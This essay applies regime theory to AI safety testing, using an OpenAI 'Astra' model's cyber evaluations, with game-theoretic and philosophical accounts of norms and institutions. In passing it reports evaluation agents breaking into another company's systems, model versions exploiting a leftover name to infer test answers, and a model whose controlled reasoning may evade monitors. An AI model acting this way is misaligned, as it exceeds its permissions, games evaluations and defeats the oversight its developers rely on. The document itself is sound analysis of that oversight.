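# What Makes an AI Safety Regime an Institution: Shared Expectations, Documents and Hardware

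## What an AI safety regime is made of

An AI safety regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures by which developers, governments and evaluators handle the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or harmful actions a system takes without being asked. Much of the present regime dates from 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an office to test the most capable models, and leading American developers agreed to let government testers see those models before release. Most of that testing is voluntary. Scholars of international relations also use the word "regime" for comparable arrangements in trade, finance and the protection of diplomats, and they disagree about how much regimes matter and what they consist of. A regime has visible parts, such as policies, offices, test suites and data centres.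 It may also, or instead, consist of its members' shared expectations about how the others will behave and their shared understanding of what the rules mean.

### One model's route to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. The company works under a frontier safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only the goal.

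OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the result is less impressive because its training data may have included some of those flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its tests, describes a task on which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in through a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

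Security experts at OpenAI also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, with instructions to supervise it but give it no ideas. Astra broke the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the commercial version's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break the commercial version. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran its own challenges. Astra solved 86 of the 226 in one suite, some of them by using previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still concluded that Astra was Critical, which required someone to weigh these findings against each other and decide what "hardened" covers.

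OpenAI announced its conclusion on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and had tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, so monitors that read this reasoning may miss more.

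The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the clearest example of the government's side. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models before launch, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for both Astra models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) cites AISI's own figures, which show that the test took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the run cost about $50 in computing, and OpenAI said that AISI had used a pre-release version. The public version went on sale two weeks before the results came out, with tighter safeguards than the version AISI used.

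A test of this kind does not license a model for release. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at AISI's American counterpart until January 2025, recalls that its staff kept having to explain that they were not certifying anything as safe. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) describes a narrow range of tests for specific risks, which left the company to decide whether to release.

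"Compute" here means the chips and data centres that AI models run on, or the amount of calculation they perform. These two releases required at least the following:

| Kind of part | In the Astra releases |
|---|---|
| People | OpenAI's researchers and security experts; staff whom the monitoring system can page to stop a job; AISI's testers; 14 outside experts whose answers helped set one biology threshold |
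| Offices and companies | OpenAI; AISI; Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the harder tests; Irregular; SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested biological capabilities; four private firms that tried to break the safeguards |
| Documents | The Preparedness Framework; the system card, which OpenAI corrected and extended on three dates in September; AISI's published results |
| Tests | ExploitBench and its fresh version; Irregular's challenges; Zero Energy |
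| Models | Both Astra models; versions of them without safeguards; the older GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison; other models that attacked Astra or monitored it |
| Compute | About 200,000 hours on an A100-class chip for one measured portion of the automated attacks on Astra's safeguards; the monitoring of Astra's work with tools |

The 200,000 hours would keep a single chip busy for about 23 years, and OpenAI counts only Astra's own computation, not that of the attacking models. Models serve as the system under test, as attackers and as guards. The table has no row for AISI's expectation that it would get the next model too, or for OpenAI's expectation that AISI would want it.

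### Regime, institution, organisation, artefact

Writers on AI governance often use "institution" for a body with a mandate and staff. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a blueprint for new government bodies on AI, analyses an institution by its purpose, its geography (who belongs and how far its jurisdiction reaches) and its capacity (its people and infrastructure). A body with members, offices and a budget is better called an "organisation". The AI Security Institute, for example, describes itself as a directorate of a government department and a "state-backed organisation".

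An institution in the wider sense is a lasting social arrangement that assigns roles and rules, such as marriage or trial by jury. Pre-release testing plausibly qualifies, since it assigns roles to the developer who hands over a model and the evaluator who probes it, and has rules about what each may do with the results. The AI safety regime includes this testing and the companies' own policies, along with the beliefs behind both. If the regime lasts and keeps assigning roles, it is an institution with a particular subject matter. An artefact is a made thing that a regime uses, such as a document, a model, a test suite, a chip or a data centre.

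In the Astra case, pre-release testing is easy to distinguish from the several organisations that do it. In the United States the job belongs to an office in the Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023. Under its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had done more than 40 evaluations so far. Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that all five major American developers were now taking part, and that the office's main work had stayed largely the same through its change of name.

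Artefacts are replaced even faster, though testing continued in each of these cases. AISI was using a simulated network called The Last Ones in April 2026 and had built a series of harder ones by December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests because models had reached the top of the scale. It dropped a biology test partly because some versions of the model had used a name that a programmer left in the test environment to work out how many right answers each question had.

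An organisation can also continue to exist while part of its work stops. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published in La Nación in November 2026, the American office had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. It still had $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

### Krasner's four components

The standard definition of a regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. His *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) defines it as a set of implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations ..." in an area of international relations. Krasner had states in mind. Applying his definition to AI safety stretches it, because the AI safety regime depends at least as much on a handful of companies as on states, and many of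 its dealings stay inside one country, but the four components carry over well enough.

Principles are "beliefs of fact, causation, and rectitude". In the Astra case, the belief of fact is that a model can now find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. The causal belief is that severe harm could follow, either from a malicious user or from a model that acts without authorisation. OpenAI names both risks and adds a belief about what is right, that a developer should be willing to slow down when its protections are not good enough.

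Krasner defines norms as standards of behaviour in terms of rights and obligations. The clearest candidate for a norm in AI safety is that a developer should not be the only judge of its own model. According to Reich, outside testers let companies credibly deny "grading our own homework".

Krasner defines rules as "specific prescriptions or proscriptions for action". OpenAI's framework supplies one: once a model reaches Critical, the company must have stronger safeguards in place during development as well as before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had settled a voluntary framework for such tests. A month later the text was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Krasner allows for implicit rules as well as explicit ones, but this framework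 is explicit only to the people who have seen it, and everyone else has to guess what to expect from it.

Decision-making procedures are "prevailing practices for making and implementing collective choice". Developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, evaluators from across the government may take part in testing, and an interagency taskforce collects their feedback. The procedure also includes who gets to test, which can change quickly. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but it withdrew the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph. Both positions are consistent with the norm that someone outside the company should examine a model before release.

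Krasner also requires that conduct under a regime rest on more than short-term self-interest, a condition the AI case might not meet. He borrows an example from Robert Jervis, another political scientist. The limits that both sides observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing sanctuaries, were not a regime, because they rested on calculations of the moment and behaviour changed when interests and power did. AI testing sounds similar in Reich's account. He doubts that the original 2023 deal was hard to negotiate, since outside tests give a company credibility and some protection if a disaster leads to lawsuits. To his knowledge, no company had left by March 2025, after a change of president, which looks like the persistence expected of a regime. But Reich also thinks the companies' incentives hadn't changed, so their staying doesn't show whether they were following a norm or their own interests.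 A better test would be whether a developer let the testers in when it had a lot to lose by doing so. OpenAI's delays to Astra come somewhat closer to this, though after the Hugging Face break-in the company had plenty of selfish reasons to be careful.

Krasner's definition is also ambiguous. In it, expectations converge *around* principles, norms, rules and procedures, so the regime could be those four components, with the expectations as a sign that they have taken hold, or it could be the convergence. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's earlier definition, which Krasner quotes as consistent with his own, describes "sets of governing arrangements" and leaves expectations out. Neither definition includes an office, a test or a chip, though it is hard to see how anyone would have applied the Critical threshold to Astra without all three.

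### What it consists of, and what has to last

What a regime consists of at a given moment is a different question from what has to continue for it to be the same regime five years later. An orchestra consists tonight of certain players and instruments, but it may be the same orchestra in forty years with none of them. Similarly, The Last Ones may have been a genuine part of British testing in April, even though the testing carried on with other networks. The change of networks doesn't show that tests were never part of the regime. Nor does the need for some test to evaluate a model mean that the regime depends on this one.

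A government that wants pre-release testing to outlast its own term should spend its money according to what the regime is made of. If the regime is its texts, the government should pass a statute, since the American office had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026 and draft bills to give it one had stalled. If the regime is its equipment, the government should pay for test networks and compute. Zero Energy is a discouraging precedent, because it took five months to build and two models solved it the first time AISI used it, although the skill of building such networks presumably keeps its value longer than any one network. If the regime is a set of habits, the government should pay to keep experienced staff and test every major model, so that both sides come to treat testing as routine. Reich offers some support for this last view. Congress never authorised the American institute, which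 ran on what he calls "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, and the companies kept coming anyway. But he also thinks that AI research is an immature profession, with far weaker norms of responsibility than medicine or law, which would make habits slow to develop. A company that wants its safety policy to survive a change of management faces the same choice.

The definition of a regime also affects whether we think one has ended when a president revokes an executive order or a minister renames a testing office. Krasner would ask whether the principles and norms had changed or only the rules and procedures. Someone who identifies the regime with its texts would check whether the access agreements still stand. Someone who identifies it with conduct would hardly care about the name, and would ask whether developers still send their models to the American office and what now happens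 to the results. That person would have reason to worry about the end of publication, and also about the statement by two former officials, in the Associated Press report, that the White House had asked the office's staff to report to it informally.

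## The institution as shared expectations

On one reading of Krasner's definition, the regime is the convergence of expectations itself, and the policies, offices and tests are tools its members use. A developer tests its models because it expects its rivals to test theirs, and they test for the same reason. Acting on these expectations confirms them, so the arrangement can last without outside support. "Shared expectations" here means what each member predicts the others will do and what it believes the others consider it obliged to do. They are shared in that each member knows the others think the same way.

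Keohane's *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) comes close to this view. He compares regimes to contracts between parties with long-term aims, and thinks their most important functions are to establish "stable mutual expectations about others' patterns of behavior" and working relationships that can adapt to new situations. Members frequently change, bend or break particular rules.

### Ink on paper

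Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, reaches a similar position from a puzzle about law. In *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored*, an extract from his book *The Republic of Beliefs*, he asks why "ink on paper" makes drivers slow down for a new speed limit and traffic wardens chase the few who don't. The obvious answer is the threat of punishment, which depends on officials carrying it out. Economists who studied law used to assume that police officers, tax officers and judges would simply do their jobs. Basu rejects this assumption in *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*, an essay on his book in ThePrint, because officials have aims of their own. Why the warden writes a ticket therefore needs explaining as much as why the driver slows down.

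Basu argues that a law changes what people believe about each other while leaving their options the same. The driver expects a ticket, and the warden expects trouble from a superior for ignoring speeders. The law works as a focal point, making one of several possible outcomes stand out so that people can settle on it without discussion. Basu finds an early form of the idea in David Hume, who pointed out in 1742 that a tyrant can personally hurt very few people, so his power has to rest on people's opinions, or on what they presume other people's opinions to be.

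Such expectations can sustain an arrangement that its members dislike. In Basu's example, a person who rejects caste follows its rules for fear of being ostracised, and the neighbours fear being ostracised themselves if they refuse to take part. An AI safety regime could get stuck in the same way, with every company running tests that its own staff think are useless.

Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested Basu's idea experimentally by manipulating what participants believed about the legal environment. They concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough by itself, especially in developing countries where enforcement is unreliable. The result supports the claim that a text does little without the right beliefs. It is weaker evidence about a handful of AI companies, which can watch each other closely and employ people to do so.

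### Convention and common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis analyzed such expectations in *Convention* (1969). He began with coordination problems, in which people gain by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and don't care which of two restaurants they go to. If each expects the other to go to Luigi's, both go there, and neither has any reason to go elsewhere.

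For Lewis, a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform;
- everyone would feel the same way about some alternative regularity that is incompatible with the first.

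Driving on the right qualifies, because everyone would have been just as happy to drive on the left if the others did. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions. He also required all of this to be common knowledge in the group, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

*What Is Common Knowledge?* (2012) points out that the endless series is the usual formula but not the one Lewis gave. Some philosophers reject the series as a requirement, since it looks impossible for any real person to work through. Lewis started from a public state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe in. It indicates to everyone that the others have the same reason, and also that some further thing is true. If five developers sign a testing agreement on the same stage, the ceremony can be such a state of affairs. If each receives the same text in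 a private letter, all five know the terms, but none knows whether the others do. An unpublished text, like that of the White House framework in its first month, can give outsiders neither knowledge of the terms nor common knowledge of them.

### The testing game

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model. Each has to choose Test or Skip without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and stand for everything each developer cares about, including money, reputation and safety.

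| A developer's payoff | The other tests | The other skips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test | 3 | 0 |
| Skip | 2 | 2 |

If both test, customers and governments trust the industry and both developers do well. A developer that tests alone is delayed and gains nothing, because it loses customers to the rival's untested model, which also damages trust in the industry. A developer that skips testing gets a modest payoff whatever the other does.

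Let p be the probability a developer assigns to the other's testing. Testing is then worth 3p + 0(1 − p), or 3p, on average, and skipping is worth 2, so testing is better when p is greater than 2/3. Both testing and both skipping are equilibria, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which they test, but a developer that thinks its rival will probably test will still skip if p is less than 2/3.

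Say that p starts at 0.5. Testing is worth 1.5 and skipping is worth 2, so both developers skip. They then sign an agreement that raises p to 0.8 but contains no fines or subsidies and doesn't make testing cheaper. Testing is now worth 2.4 and skipping is still worth 2, so both test. The agreement has changed what they do without changing any payoff, which makes it a pure case of what Basu calls ink on paper.

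If a new text replaced the agreement but each developer still put the chance of the other's testing at 0.8, testing would still be worth 2.4 against 2, and it would continue. If the agreement stayed the same but a rumour that one company was skipping tests brought p back down to 0.5, testing would again be worth 1.5, and it would stop. In this game, anyone who knows p can predict what the developers will do without reading the agreement.

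This is the best argument for the expectations view, though it is persuasive partly because it holds p fixed while the text changes. In practice, a company often learns from a rewritten policy that its rival has changed its mind, so the text and p tend to change together. The game does show that a text that doesn't change any payoffs can affect conduct only by changing p.

It also shows why common knowledge matters. The rival makes the same calculation and will test only if its own estimate is above 2/3. Suppose that a developer which hasn't seen the agreement always skips, and that each developer which has seen it thinks there is an 80% chance that the other has too. If everyone who has seen it tests, p is 0.8 and testing makes sense. But if each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other has seen it, p cannot be higher than 0.6. Testing is then worth at most 1.8, so both skip, even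 if both have read the agreement and like every clause.

Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part, while each can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is a problem for Lewis, because his definition of a convention requires an alternative convention. Skipping is not one, since a developer that skips gets 2 either way and has no reason to want the other to skip too. Mutual testing would therefore not be a convention. The philosopher Seumas Miller, who raised the objection, thinks that hunting stag is intuitively a possible convention and that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative. Miller seems right here, because pre-release testing would be no less of an institution if its only alternatives were bad. The details of testing fit Lewis's definition better,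 since developers presumably gain from reporting results on the same benchmarks, and any of several benchmarks would do.

### Rules in equilibrium

Hindriks and Guala (2014) argue in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* that an institution needs both shared expectations and rules, and that it is a set of rules in equilibrium.

Rules are not enough, because some have no effect. In 2010 ten French ministers proposed repealing a law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers, which nobody had tried to enforce for a long time. Even a speed limit that everyone knows may not describe how people drive. In many American states with a limit of 65 miles per hour, many cars travel between 65 and 75. Hindriks and Guala sketch how this could be stable. The police ignore cars slightly over the limit, fine some of those around 75, and fine all that go faster. Drivers know this and keep below 75, so the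 police have no reason to chase them. This makes the effective limit about 75.

The same could happen to a frontier safety policy. If a company's policy promised six weeks of outside testing, but everyone in the industry had come to expect two, the institution would be two weeks of testing. *Institutions and their strength* treats such a gap between what people do and the standard they are supposed to meet as the mark of a weak institution.

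Being an equilibrium is not enough to make a practice an institution either. In a stag hunt, a hunter who goes after hares gets the same payoff whatever the others do, and so needn't think about them. Hindriks and Guala therefore count hunting stag as an institution but not hunting hare. By their standard, mutual testing would be an institution, while mutual skipping would only be a habit two companies happen to share.

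On this account, an institution also requires people to coordinate on a signal. The main example is land. If two people try to use the same field, they fight and each gets 0. If one uses it and the other stays away, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. Under a rule that the first to arrive may use the field, the order of arrival is the signal, and each person gets 1.5 on average if both are equally likely to arrive first. In AI safety, a capability threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level could be the signal.

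This definition is still too broad, because it also covers the behavior of some butterflies. When a male *Pararge aegeria* flies into a patch of sunlight that another male already occupies, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. The butterflies have something like a property rule, but they can't adopt a different one. People can put their rule into words and think of alternatives, so Hindriks and Guala also require that members be able to represent the equilibrium in symbols.

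Rules still have a role in their account, as statements of a pattern that people already have reason to follow or could come to follow. The account doesn't require any particular document, but a replacement has to state a rule that members will act on. If the new text names a different signal, such as a lower capability threshold, members may end up in a different equilibrium.

Binmore (2015) disputes the combination in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, arguing that Lewis's equilibrium theory is fundamental. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, contrasts two views of rules. The economist Douglass North takes the rules as given and asks how people behave under them, while others treat the rules themselves as part of a larger equilibrium. The second view fits AI safety better because the companies write most of their own rules and can rewrite them. We therefore have to explain why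 they keep a rule as well as why they follow it.

### What others think one ought to do

So far, p has been a prediction about conduct. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls this kind of belief an empirical expectation. She distinguishes it from a normative expectation, which is a belief about what others think one ought to do. A developer might be confident that its rival will test, but also that nobody would blame it for skipping tests itself. Or it might see every other company skip them and still expect fierce criticism for doing the same. Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) note that the two expectations can conflict in places with systemic corruption.

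Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm as a rule that enough people in a group know applies to a certain kind of situation and conditionally prefer to follow. They prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others might punish or reward them. She does not require the number of followers to be common knowledge. People can differ on how many is "enough", and each person's preference depends on whether they think their own threshold has been reached.

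A norm in this sense can exist without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and leave them owing a favour. The effort they put into avoiding such debts is evidence that a norm of reciprocity existed. A developer that relabelled a major release as a minor update to avoid a testing rule would be behaving much like the Ik.

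The distinction also gives outside observers more to look for. A developer may quietly drop testing when costs rise if it expects its rivals to test but not to object when it doesn't. If it expects objections, it will probably prepare a justification first. However, some philosophers argue that obligation involves more than Bicchieri's normative expectations, which are beliefs about other people's beliefs.

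### When skipping pays whatever the other does

The testing game is a favorable case for the expectations view, because a developer that is sure its rival will test wants to test too. Suppose we change one payoff, so that a developer that skips testing while the other tests gets 4, because it reaches the market first and still benefits from the trust created by its rival's testing.

| A developer's payoff | The other tests | The other skips |
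|---|---:|---:|
| Test | 3 | 0 |
| Skip | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Testing is still worth 3p, but skipping is now worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, which is larger for every p. At p = 0.8, testing is worth 2.4 and skipping 3.6. Even a developer certain that its rival will test gets 4 by skipping and only 3 by testing. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. In a single round, an agreement that only raised p would not lead either developer to test.

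Developers release models again and again, however. Suppose that after each round there is a 3/4 chance of another, so that they can expect four rounds on average. Compare a developer that always skips with one that tests until the other skips, and then skips for good. The total payoffs are:

| A developer's total payoff | The other tests until crossed | The other always skips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test until crossed | 12 | 6 |
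| Always skip | 10 | 8 |

Two conditional testers each get 3 per round, or 12 over the expected four rounds. A developer that always skips against a conditional tester gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the three further rounds it can expect, or 10 in total. If p is now the chance that the other developer is a conditional tester, testing conditionally is worth 6 + 6p and always skipping is worth 8 + 2p, so testing conditionally is better when p is above 1/2. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma back into something like the original testing game, in which expectations decide the outcome. Two developers that each expect the other to skip forever will still skip forever, so repetition doesn't guarantee testing.

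The result fails if the chance of another round is below 1/2, because a developer then does better by skipping tests at once, even against a conditional tester. A company that believes the next model will settle the race has little reason to care about later rounds. Each developer also has to find out whether the other really tested, which is much harder than seeing whether it released a model.

Sanctions can also lead developers to test. Suppose there is a single round, with a fine of 3 for skipping. If both developers are certain that a regulator will impose the fine, a developer who skips gets 1 against a tester and −1 against a skipper, and testing is better against either. If they think the chance of a fine is 50%, skipping yields 2.5 or 0.5 on average, and testing is better only when p is above 1/2. If they think the chance is 30%, skipping yields 3.1 or 1.1, and they skip whatever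 they expect of each other. The text of the law is the same in all three cases, and only the developers' belief about the regulator differs. Basu would add that the regulator's willingness to act depends on what it expects from courts and ministers. The fine also has to be large enough, since a fine of 0.5 would not produce testing even if it were certain.

Bicchieri describes a third way. In her version of the dilemma, two people who both cooperate receive 3 each and two who both defect receive 1 each. If only one defects, that person receives 4 and the other nothing. Someone who cares only about the money most wants to defect while the other cooperates. Someone who follows a cooperative norm, and believes that the other does too, ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third and being cheated last. With those rankings the dilemma becomes a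 coordination game, although the sums of money are the same. Normative expectations can therefore sustain cooperation in a single round by changing what people want. It is much less clear that they would have this effect on a company with investors to satisfy than on the researchers who work there.

We don't know which of these games the developers are playing. If Reich is right about the companies' incentives, the game may be neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, since a company gains from outside tests even if its rivals don't use them. If testing alone were worth more than 2 in the original game, a developer would test regardless of what it expected the others to do, and shared expectations wouldn't explain why it tested. The best evidence for the expectations view would be a developer that cut back its testing on learning that a rival had done so, with its costs and benefits otherwise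 unchanged.

### The objection from power

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distrusted the vocabulary of regimes. In "Cave! Hic Dragones", an essay published alongside Krasner's definition, she argued that it makes international arrangements look more settled than they are and diverts attention from power. In her view, someone had the power to set the terms, and the arrangement changes when bargaining power or perceived interests change. Her objection to the testing game would be that it starts after someone has already fixed the payoffs.

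*Theories of International Regimes* (Haggard and Simmons, 1987) describes cases that fit her suspicion. The nineteenth-century norms on foreign investment, which some governments violated, were really European expectations, mainly British ones. Where Keohane saw a postwar oil regime, Haggard and Simmons see a few dominant companies, the national rules of the producing countries and occasional American intervention. The expectations of the United States, Britain and France had hardly converged during the Suez crisis, when the United States used oil to put pressure on the other two. American interests, and the power to back them, explain the outcome well enough.

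Haggard and Simmons also worry that a loosely described norm can seem intact whatever states do. Strange and others argued that practices such as industrial targeting had undermined the trade regime. John Ruggie, another regime theorist, thought these practices were consistent with a broader understanding that governments would balance economic efficiency against social stability. Haggard and Simmons reply that it is hard to imagine any state abandoning such a norm, and that Ruggie's approach is therefore biased towards finding continuity. Similarly, if the norm in AI safety is only that someone outside the company should examine a model, the regime can lose most of its testers and still count as intact. The expectations view therefore needs to specify what members expect, from whom and when.

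Keohane's reply accepts that powerful actors set constraints and that the others choose within them, so a voluntary agreement can be very unequal. He adds that the terms will depend on who needs the agreement more. The testing game can represent this. If a small developer gets only 1 from skipping, because its customers insist on tests, it will test whenever p is above 1/3. A large developer that gets 2.7 from skipping will test only when p is above 0.9. If p is 0.8, the small developer tests and the large one doesn't, so the small one will probably have to make concessions to bring the large one in. Expectations alone would not explain why the resulting rules suited the large developer.

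Keohane argues that the rise and fall of regimes doesn't depend only on the power behind them. The theory of hegemonic stability holds that regimes are strong when one state dominates and collapse when power is dispersed. Keohane objects that this doesn't explain why regimes change later than power does, or why some institutions last longer than others in the same field. In his later book *After Hegemony*, he argues that cooperation can continue after the dominant state has declined, partly because maintaining an existing regime is easier than creating a new one.

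The two games suggest when he is right. Suppose a powerful government punishes skipping so heavily that everyone tests, and each developer comes to believe there is a 0.95 chance that the other will test. The government then loses its ability to punish. In the original testing game, testing is worth 2.85 and skipping is worth 2, so the developers keep testing. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, testing is worth 2.85 and skipping is worth 3.9, so they stop immediately. A regime can outlast the power that created it if its members now want to do what the others do. Strange's objection is much stronger where power was making members act against their interests all along.

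The dealings between American developers and Britain's AI Security Institute provide some evidence for each side. Washington asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, which is the kind of fact Strange thought regime theorists overlooked. But the working relationship evidently survived until Washington dropped the request, as Keohane would expect, though it was never tested by a lasting refusal.

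## The institution as shared meanings

In the testing game, both developers knew what counted as testing, but real developers have to work that out. One company might run a few hundred automated questions over a weekend and call it a pre-release test, while another spends six weeks with outside experts. If each is 90% confident that the other "will test", both predictions can come true and the second company can still feel cheated.

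Some theorists therefore think that an institution consists of shared meanings, its members' common understanding of what acts and things count as. These meanings determine how members will describe an action afterwards and whether anyone owes the others an explanation, whereas predictions are about what others will do.

### X counts as Y

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known account of such meanings, chiefly in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). His formula is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as a ten-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). People can buy things with it only because they collectively accept it as money. Searle calls this a status function, a function that a thing or person can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status. The status brings rights and duties.

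Searle also distinguishes rules that regulate an activity from rules that create one. People could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use, but nobody could checkmate anyone without the rules of chess. He calls rules that create an activity constitutive, and thinks they fit his formula.

Several important facts in AI safety have this form too:

| What happens (X) | What it counts as (Y) | Context (C) | What follows |
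|---|---|---|---|
| A model does well enough on cyber tests | Crossing the Critical threshold | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI owes stronger safeguards during development |
| A company halts some training for two weeks | A pause | Arguments between developers about how fast to go | The company can claim to have kept a promise |
| A company's agents break into another company's systems | A safety incident | Developers' reviews of their own conduct | The company owes an account of what went wrong |

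The events in the first column don't by themselves determine what they count as. If a power failure halted training for two weeks, nobody would call the halt a pause in this sense. An agent that breaks into a system may be passing a test if that system was its target.

A test score doesn't determine a model's status either. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but bases the final decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It can assign the status even when it is unsure about the capability. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable.

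Searle's formula fits money better than it fits "Critical". A society that treats certain pieces of paper as money can't be wrong that they are money. But everyone could be wrong about whether a model can break into hardened systems, and a model that can do so is just as dangerous if its developer calls it High. To call a model Critical is to make a factual claim about it and also to give it a status that obliges people to act, and the formula explains only the status.

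An institution may be able to outlast its artefacts. Searle imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall crumbles to a line of stones, but everyone still treats the line as a boundary. However, the stones only stop people who accept them as a boundary, and much of AI safety is about attackers and models that might not.

### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI applied the Critical label to Astra in stages. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing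 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company's largest planned training run was on hold and a significant number of other jobs were still paused, though smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

The framework requires stronger safeguards during development even for a Critical model that OpenAI never intends to release. The company also committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

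It is unclear whether this halt ever happened. OpenAI announced the designation in the same post as its judgement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. If the commitment applies only once a model has the designation, OpenAI never had to halt anything. If it applied from 7 August, whether OpenAI complied depends on when it had specified the new standards and whether stopping some work on a model counts as halting its development. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in August 2026 it was still planning the revision.

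The Critical label also permitted more than its name suggests, because OpenAI could sell a model once it judged the safeguards sufficient. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported in late October, still citing the framework's April 2025 version, that OpenAI had released Terra, a much cheaper Critical model, with the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI's own example of a job for Terra was reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. OpenAI had written in the framework that models at this level "should be treated with extreme caution". Selling a model for routine office work is compatible with that if the protections work, but many readers in 2025 would not have guessed that the phrase allowed it.

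Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Many other people then had to act on the label for it to have any effect. Engineers had to move their work onto more secure systems. If the monitoring system raised its most serious kind of alert, the teams on call were expected to pause the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Customers had to put up with safeguards that sometimes stop legitimate tasks. All these people could dislike the decision and still accept it in Searle's sense, which includes going along with something grudgingly.

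OpenAI needed no outside agreement for the label to take effect, and the label gave its rivals no duties. Those test results count as "Critical" only within one company's framework. The framework is a much smaller institution than money, and a weaker one, because OpenAI can redefine the status it assigns.

### Breaches and excuses

In *International organization* (1986), the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie made meaning central to the study of regimes. They began with the usual definition of a regime as an institution around which expectations converge. If that is right, a regime is intersubjective, meaning that it exists in its members' common understanding of acceptable conduct. We therefore have to know how its members understand the regime to know the regime itself.

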